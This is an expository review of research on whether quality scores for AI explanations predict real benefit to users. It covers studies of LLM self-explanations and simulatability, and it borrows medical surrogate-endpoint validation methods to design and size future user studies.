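If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test of free-form written explanations, which they call counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and works out how the model should answer changed versions of the question. The researchers then put the changed questions to the model. An explanation's precision is

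precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (questions for which the reader could infer an answer).

A second measure, generality, is higher when those questions are more varied. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is relevant to more kinds of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question.

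On yes-or-no factual questions, people's inferences from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. This match rate, called precision, could detect very bad explanations. It fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected. But no group made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from the 80% how much the explanations helped. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may predict a model's answers from what they know about the world and ignore the explanation.

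Precision barely correlated with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the model easier to predict.

### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. The researchers asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 yes-or-no questions. They changed the questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. In the first phase, volunteers saw only the original question and GPT-4's answer. In the second, they also saw its explanation.

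Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each phase, the gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions. Hong and Roth give no significance test with these figures. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 700) ≈ 0.026,

which is larger than the gain itself. Comparing each person's two answers to the same question could give a more precise estimate, but the published averages don't support the researchers' claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy.

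The rise in confidence is much larger, but the explanations may not have caused all of it, because the phase with explanations came second and people may feel surer of a prediction when they return to it. Explanations also don't always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none in a study of about 200 people. Average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups (p = .652).

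The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule that covers the new question, because people can then apply it. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, the volunteers had to guess. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a detail that turned out not to matter. One read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

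### Written explanations and people's decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer benefit. In one of its three experiments, 80 university students each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four wrong. The students were in four groups of 20.

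| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (p < .001), and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Because six answers in ten were right,

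accuracy = 0.6 × (right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (wrong answers corrected).

By this formula, about 16 of the 24 points gained over the AI's answer alone came from students accepting right answers more often, and about 8 came from students correcting wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make students agree with the AI. The evidence for better error correction is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

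The other two experiments used visual puzzles in which students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose significantly when they saw the explanation (from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, p = .010).

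In the second puzzle experiment, 100 students worked in five groups. The group without AI help was 24.6% accurate. The four groups with help were between 53.5% and 60.5% accurate, with no significant differences between them. Students who read written explanations corrected the AI's errors in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw the AI's probabilities. The test across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055), so the experiment gives reason to suspect that written explanations make errors harder to catch but doesn't establish it. The explanation and probability groups also got their advice from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

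Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, while readers of a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. Fok and Weld's account is also consistent with the results, because a student can check each step of an argument against the text of an LSAT question. The experiments also differed in the models they used, so they can't separate these reasons from others.

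A written explanation may do little to improve readers' accuracy when they can't check its reasons. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 320 people judged whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Readers can't confirm from a student's profile that the student passed, so they can't verify the argument.

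Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy (p = .44), but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why people's accuracy didn't improve even though the AI was fairly accurate.

None of these experiments compared written explanations that had different quality scores. They show that such explanations can help a great deal or hardly at all, but not whether a score could predict how much an explanation would help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that there is no standard measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

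### Software that does the participant's task

One way to build a better score is to have software do the same task as a study participant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced SimEvals, which does this. Researchers choose a task, such as forward simulation or finding errors in training data. For each kind of explanation, they train an algorithm to do the task using the information a person would see. If the algorithm does much better with one kind, that kind contains more information useful for the task.

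The researchers compared the algorithm's results with people's on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used the human results from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 people, 20 for each kind of explanation, who made 15 predictions in the final test. Rong and colleagues report that when people did much better with one explanation than another, the algorithm did too.

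That is encouraging, but large differences are the easiest to reproduce. Hase and Bansal found only one significant gain, so their results are of little use for checking smaller differences. The algorithm also uses whatever information helps it, while a person may misread a chart or trust a familiar word. Rong and colleagues agree with the developers that, for this reason, SimEvals can't yet replace studies with people. Its best use is to screen out explanations that lack the necessary information before researchers recruit participants.

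A computed score has matched human data more closely on the narrower question of how easily people can tell what a single unit in an image-recognition network responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 human responses about such units. The study also tested two simple predictors of which units people would find easy, how localized and how sparse a unit's activity was, but neither had a meaningful relationship with people's performance.

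In one interpretability task, people look at example images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the machine interpretability score, which uses software to make this choice by measuring how similar the images look. The score agreed well with the human data.

This is a good example of how to develop a score, because the researchers checked it against many human responses to the same task. A deletion score, by contrast, doesn't imitate anything a user does. Still, recognizing what a unit responds to is very different from making a better decision, so the score's agreement with human responses doesn't show that units with higher scores would help anyone use the network.

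*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that people could exploit to inflate similar scores for written descriptions of a model's internal features.

### Language models as readers

Language models need no training for each new task, so researchers can use them as readers on a large scale. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured

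normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30% to 20%, so the gain is a third.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers predicted the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

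Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer but had no access to the original model's reasoning. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so about nine-tenths of it remained. The drop was smaller for the other four families. Models' own explanations therefore contained some extra information about how they decide, but a reader can apparently predict a model fairly well from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. This makes a high gain weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside the model.

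Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report a much less favorable result in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write short explanations of the Shapley values from a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models then stood in for non-expert readers on five tasks.

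| Task | Accuracy without a written explanation | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Detect an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four tasks were not significant, but the study had only 60 test weeks and could have missed modest gains. For the fifth task, the researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past consumption, too low in winter and too high in summer. The written explanations presented the resulting forecasts as sensible, and the readers detected half as many of the bad forecasts (p < .001).

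The readers also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts with an explanation (98.3% against 95.0%). So explanations made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. Their average accuracy across normal and unreliable forecasts fell from 62.5% to 56.7%.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations also inflated confidence, whatever their content. The results for this claim are less firm. In the first task, adding an explanation to the data did not significantly raise confidence (p = .62). In the second, real explanations raised it significantly, but the effect of placebo explanations narrowly missed significance (p = .051).

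All the written explanations were of the kind that had scored well, so the study can't show whether lower-scoring ones would have been worse. In every comparison in the table, the language models acting as readers had the Shapley values, whether or not they also had a written explanation. A language model can use those numbers directly, but the explanations are meant for people who can't. Those people might gain more from the text than the language models did, or they might be reassured by it even more.

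*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) compared better and worse explanations, written by language models, of how programs play the survival game Crafter. An evaluator model drew predictions from each explanation, for instance that the program would act differently if it had no iron, and the researchers ran the program to check the predictions.

Explanations written by three of the methods scored about 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% to 18% of the predictions made from them came true. A fourth method tested the claims in each draft by running the program, and removed those that failed. Its explanations were slightly less fluent (0.97), but 46% of the predictions came true. Choosing a method by its fluency score would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The 46% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because each explanation led to its own set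 of predictions and some sets may have been easier.

Correctness scores for written reasoning, like those for saliency maps, are not interchangeable. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues studied the steps that language models write out before they answer. To compute several of the scores, researchers alter these steps, for example by inserting a mistake, and measure how much the model's answer depends on them. When Sun, Wang and colleagues trained models to do better on one of these scores, another score of the same type improved in only 96 of 144 comparisons.

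### How closely language models match human readers

Hong and Roth gave the test of predicting GPT-4 to language models as well as people. On the questions that people had answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two readers who toss coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. Kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

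κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a language model and a person would agree 50% of the time by chance, agreeing 60% of the time gives a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model whose agreement with people is this low can't replace an individual reader.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues had a better result on changed versions of questions from the same collection, with a kappa of 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people. This may be partly because they tested their annotators beforehand and told them to work out what followed logically from the explanation, whereas Hong and Roth asked volunteers to guess what a "robot" would say. Language models may be good substitutes for trained annotators who follow strict rules, but poor ones for ordinary users.

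In Hong and Roth's study, the language models used in place of readers often disagreed with individual people, and their average benefit from explanations was also too high. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. These averages aren't exactly comparable, because the language models also read explanations by two models other than GPT-4. The models used as readers could apparently decline to answer, too, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even so, a developer who relied on them would expect a far larger benefit than people got.

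Explanations also helped the stronger language model and people on different types of questions. People gained most, 6 points, on questions with an added fact, where the stronger model had little room to improve. The model gained consistently on questions that swapped words such as "all" and "some", where people gained only 2 points. The human gains are too uncertain to rank, because there were 100 human predictions for each type of question in each phase, but they don't suggest that the language model could have identified the questions on which explanations help people most.

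## Study designs that could settle the question

It can take years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths, so medical researchers often measure its effect on a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumor size, instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials have a surrogate measure as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Over about four decades, statisticians have developed tests of whether a surrogate is good enough, and researchers could apply the same tests to explanation scores.

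Nobody who studies explanations seems to have made this comparison. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes removal-based scores as "surrogates" for an explanation's correctness, not for its benefit to users. The closest work is *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which applies the medical methods to automated tests of products built on language models.

| In medicine | For explanations |
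|---|---|
| Treatment | Explanation method |
| Surrogate, such as blood pressure | Explanation score |
| Outcome that matters, such as survival | User benefit, such as better decisions |
| Trial that compares two treatments | User study that compares two methods |

### A surrogate that improved while deaths rose

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore had good reason to hope that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

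Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in every patient in the comparison, yet they more than doubled the death rate. Patients with more extra beats were in greater danger, but reducing the beats with these drugs did not reduce the danger. Similarly, people might do better on images whose maps have good deletion scores, even if a method that improves those scores doesn't help anyone.

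CAST shows that a sensible surrogate can fail, but it doesn't show that explanation scores do. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result too widely, to patients with heart conditions it hadn't studied. Evidence against an explanation score may likewise apply only to the tasks and users studied.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. As *Informed decision‐making* sets out, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, breaks this down into four conditions. Applied to explanation methods, they are:

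1. People do better with one method than with another.
2. The better method also gets a better score.
3. Better scores go with better user performance.
4. Among explanations with the same score, it makes no difference which method produced them.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If Y is the user's result, S the explanation's score and Z the method, it says that

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

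The deletion score doesn't seem to meet this condition. In Kares and colleagues' comparison of saliency maps, people did worse with LIME than with Grad-CAM even though the two methods had almost the same deletion score. The score didn't measure something that affected users, perhaps how visible the photograph was, so it couldn't fully replace a user study.

A small study can appear to meet the fourth condition only because it can't detect the remaining difference between methods. A second problem is that the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes. For example, a photograph of one large object on a plain background may get a high-scoring map and also be easy for people to judge, whatever the map shows.

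Shared causes of a surrogate and an outcome can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate is positively associated with the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this can happen even in a randomized trial, because randomizing the treatment doesn't randomize the surrogate. So randomly assigning people to explanation methods would not remove the problem.

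### Validation across many comparisons

A more practical approach is to collect many trials and check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Manyara and colleagues say that a surrogate needs this trial-level association as well as an association among individual patients. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually show the association among individuals but less often show the one across trials.

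For explanations, each user study that compares two methods would supply one data point. Researchers would then fit

difference in user benefit = a + b × (difference in score) + e,

where b is the benefit that goes with each extra point of score and e is whatever the score doesn't predict. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in benefit that the score differences account for. The same analysis gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest difference in score that reliably predicts a benefit. For RISE and LIME, the question would be whether their gap of 0.014 in deletion score exceeds that threshold. Nobody seems to have estimated it for any explanation score.

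Validating a surrogate can take a lot of evidence. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, which found that drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes and deaths. Many other surrogates are less reliable. In a review of cancer trials, 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85. A surrogate can also predict survival in one type or stage of cancer but not in another.

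Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can meet Prentice's conditions in every trial and still be useless for predicting the next one. Suppose that better-scoring maps help people find a model's biases but make it harder to tell dog breeds apart, and that the score accounts for the whole effect in both tasks. A developer with a new task couldn't tell from the score whether a new method would help. Conversely, a score could predict benefit without causing it if developers who work hard on correctness also design clearer displays.

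Schultzberg also tried the approach on 183 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same article. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and Schultzberg compared these scores with how often readers clicked. The scores had a reliability of .93 out of 1, but differences in score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in clicks. The weak link is unsurprising because clarity isn't the same as appeal, but it shows that measuring a score more precisely doesn't help predict an outcome if the score measures the wrong thing.

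### An experiment that varies one property

Explanation research has far fewer than 123 comparable trials, so the best first step is a controlled experiment. The design that Baer and colleagues used for time series is a good basis because it varied correctness at several levels while keeping the look of the heatmaps the same. A new version should add correctness levels between 70% and 100%, where the effect on users is still unclear and where good methods are more likely to score.

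The same approach could work for other properties. To vary completeness alone, researchers could show three features every time but build models in which those three account for 50%, 70% or 90% of the output. To vary length alone, they could add features to the list that have no influence on the output, which makes the explanation longer without changing its completeness.

Researchers should also vary a saliency map's appearance while keeping its score fixed. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. They produced four versions of a map that have identical scores but look very different, with some more sharply focused than others. If people do better with one version than another, the difference must come from something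 these scores don't measure.

The experiment needs both a group that gets no explanations and a group that gets placebo explanations. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, average scores on the final test were 0.129 with real explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebos. Only the difference between real and placebo explanations was significant. The researchers might have concluded that explanations help if they had compared them only with placebos, and that they don't if they had compared them only with no explanations.

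The control groups should also have the same experience apart from the explanation. In the chess study, the screen briefly blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and the score rewarded speed. The group without explanations was interrupted less often, which may have hidden some of the benefit of real explanations.

The next step, which Baer and colleagues propose, is to vary whether the model is correct separately from whether the explanation is correct. For example, researchers could tell participants that a peak in a machine's sensor readings means a fault. One simulated AI would use the peak to detect faults, while another would use a dip that often appears alongside faults but doesn't indicate one.

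| What the AI uses | What the heatmap highlights | What a participant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The peak | The peak | Accept the AI's answer |
| The peak | The dip | Accept the answer despite the heatmap |
| The dip | The dip | Notice the problem and check for a peak |
| The dip | The peak | Check for a peak, although the heatmap gives no warning |

The heatmap is correct in the first and third rows, where it shows what the AI used. If correctness helps people catch a flawed model, they should make better decisions in the third row than in the fourth. The fourth row is the most dangerous in practice, because it pairs a flawed model with a sensible-looking explanation.

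Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong answers from the AI, because the average depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the AI's accuracy,

overall gain = a × (gain when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (gain when the AI is wrong).

Suppose correct explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and by 10 points when it is wrong. The overall gain is 2.8 points with an AI that is 90% accurate, but 5.2 points with one that is 60% accurate.

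The study should measure four outcomes:

- Prediction: accuracy in forward simulation.
- Decisions: how often their final decision is right, with costlier mistakes counting for more.
- Overreliance: researchers should also record how often people reject right answers, because someone who distrusts everything would never over-rely on the AI.
- Time: how long each decision takes.

Different people should do the prediction and decision tasks, in case the prediction task makes people study the explanations more closely, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected.

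Researchers should publish their analysis plan and the smallest effect that would matter before collecting data. Baer and colleagues did this, and set a limit of 10 percentage points for their non-inferiority tests. The limit should depend on the stakes, since two extra mistakes in 20 may be tolerable in a music recommender but not in a hospital.

Finally, other teams should repeat the experiment with different tasks and with both beginners and experts. A result from abstract curves may not hold for X-rays or loan applications, just as a surrogate for survival can work in one cancer and fail in another. Testing experts would also show whether incorrect explanations mainly prevent learning or also mislead people who already know the task.

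### How many participants the experiment needs

Baer and colleagues found an inconclusive gap of .066 (6.6 percentage points) between 100% and 85% correctness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d².

The number 1.645 is for a one-sided test at the .05 level, 0.842 is for the 80% chance, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and d is the gap. With the standard deviations from the experiment,

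n = 6.18 × (0.179² + 0.237²) / 0.066² ≈ 125.

The actual groups had 51 people each, which gave a little less than a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.6 points. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but the spread with fully correct heatmaps was much wider.

The true gap could be smaller than 6.6 points, and the number of people needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. The table uses the same standard deviations.

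| True gap in accuracy | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 55 |
| 6.6 points | 125 |
| 5 points | 220 |
| 3 points | 610 |
| 1 point | 5,500 |

Asking each person more questions would help only a little, because most of the variation is between people. Doubling the test from 20 to 40 curves would reduce the number of people needed from about 125 to 112.

A full experiment could have four levels of correctness, a placebo group and a no-explanation group, each tested with both a sound and a flawed AI. That makes 12 groups, or 1,500 people at 125 per group. Paying each participant £3, as Baer and colleagues did, would cost £4,500. Testing whether the effect of correctness differs between the sound and flawed AI would take about twice as many people if that difference is also 6.6 points. Both versions are affordable with online volunteers, but finding that many radiologists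 or fraud analysts would be much harder.

### A study across many explanation methods

An experiment with artificial explanations can show whether correctness matters, but not whether real scores such as deletion identify the methods that help people. To test that, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring users' accuracy with many methods and comparing how the methods rank on accuracy with how they rank on each score. They warn that differences between methods may be hard to detect, because an earlier study found only a small difference even between having a saliency map and having none.

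The comparisons so far have included too few methods. If a study has n methods and finds a correlation of r between score and user accuracy, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With five methods, the correlation (r) must exceed .878 to be significant at the .05 level in a two-sided test. The last column shows the approximate chance of a significant result if the true correlation is .5.

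| Methods compared | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true correlation of .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .878 | 12% |
| 8 | .707 | 23% |
| 17 | .482 | 54% |
| 29 | .367 | 80% |

A study needs about 29 explanation methods for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .5 between scores and effects on users. The LATEC benchmark compared 17 methods without users, so 29 is ambitious but not unrealistic. Small variations on one method shouldn't count as separate methods, because they are likely to have similar scores and effects on users. Testing several scores together takes more data. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 89 explanations in each dataset, instead of 25 to 30, to detect an R² of .15 from seven scores.

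Researchers who add random or deliberately bad explanations to reach the target should report the correlation for real methods separately. The added explanations would get bad scores and help nobody, so they could produce a high correlation even if the score can't rank real methods. Schultzberg gives an extreme example from product testing, in which two groups of changes each have an R² of 0 but an R² of 0.81 when combined.

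Each image should appear with every method, shown to different people, so that easy images can't favor one method. A mixed-effects model can then separate the influences on each answer:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bM + cD + person + image + method.

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, M is the method's average score and D is the difference between this explanation's score and that average. The last three terms allow for differences between people, images and methods that the score doesn't explain. The coefficient b shows whether better-scoring methods help more, and c shows whether a given method helps more on the images where it scores better. These correspond roughly to the trial-level and individual-level associations in medicine, and a score could predict helpfulness at one level but not the other.

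The method term is easy to overlook, but it matters because a study might have 20,000 answers and only 29 methods. Without it, the analysis counts each answer as an independent test of the score, and b looks far more certain than it is. Researchers can also check the result by leaving out one method at a time and testing whether the others predict how well people do with it.

Noise makes real correlations look weaker. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a measure must be reliable to be valid, and explanation scores often aren't reliable. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise,

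observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of user accuracy).

If the true correlation is .6 and the two measures have reliabilities of .5 and .6, the observed correlation would be about .33 (.6 × √.30). Detecting it would take about 70 methods, compared with about 20 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

More data for each method would reduce this problem. With four times as many images per score and four times as many users per method, the reliabilities would rise to about .80 and .86. The observed correlation would then be about .50, and about 30 methods would be enough. However, more data would reduce only random noise, and the ranking of methods could still change if the researcher removed pixels in a different way.

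Using language models as readers would make such a study much cheaper, but it could add an error that more data can't remove. Schultzberg describes an automated judge that recognizes 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it is three percentage points worse at recognizing good outputs from a new version of a product, a true improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of a quarter of a point. The same kind of error could reverse a ranking of explanations if one style is easier for a language model to follow than it is for people.

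### What scores can do without full validation

Defenders of scores can reply that this standard is too high for many everyday uses. Scores don't need to predict user benefit if the goal is only to learn about the model or the explanation method. For instance, a developer checking that the code for a new method works needs evidence that the score detects known faults, such as a map that doesn't depend on the model or doesn't highlight a patch that researchers planted.

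When a person has to find a bug by reading the explanation, more evidence is needed. Researchers could give developers models with planted faults, along with higher- or lower-scoring explanations, and count the faults they find and their false alarms. A score that predicts those results would be useful for debugging even if it didn't predict whether explanations improve medical or lending decisions.

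Scores can also be used to screen out bad methods before an expensive user study. Similarly, in medicine, Manyara and colleagues say that surrogates can be ideal for early trials, which show whether a treatment has any biological effect and whether a larger trial is worthwhile. Suppose that five of 20 explanation methods help users, and screening by score keeps four of those five and rejects ten of the other 15. The user study then covers nine methods instead of 20, and the share that help users rises from 25% to 44%. At 125 people per method, the study needs 1,125 people instead of 2,500.

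In this example, screening leaves one helpful method untested. A score used for screening therefore doesn't have to rank good methods accurately, but researchers need evidence that it rarely rejects a method that would help people. They can get that evidence only by testing some of the rejected methods with users. If they tested ten chosen at random and none helped, up to about 26% of all rejected methods could still be helpful (a 95% upper limit).

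SimEvals, software that does the participant's task, may be better for screening than a deletion score. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals results with those of the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, and neither showed significant differences between the three explanation methods. The paper treats this agreement as a reason to run SimEvals before user studies, but two tests can easily both find no difference, especially when both are small. A better check would use methods that differ clearly in how much they help people and see whether the software rejects the less helpful ones.

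Even with a strong surrogate, many changes still need to be tested with users. In Schultzberg's example, an automated test predicts 60% of the variation in a product's results. If a company accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong about each change, it can approve 14% of changes and reject 6% using the automated test alone. The other 80% need a trial with users.

Schultzberg also warns that the link between score and outcome can weaken unnoticed once a company stops testing the changes it approves or rejects based on the score, and recommends that it keep testing a random sample of them. A team that screens explanations would need to do the same, particularly when it adopts a new kind of method or model.
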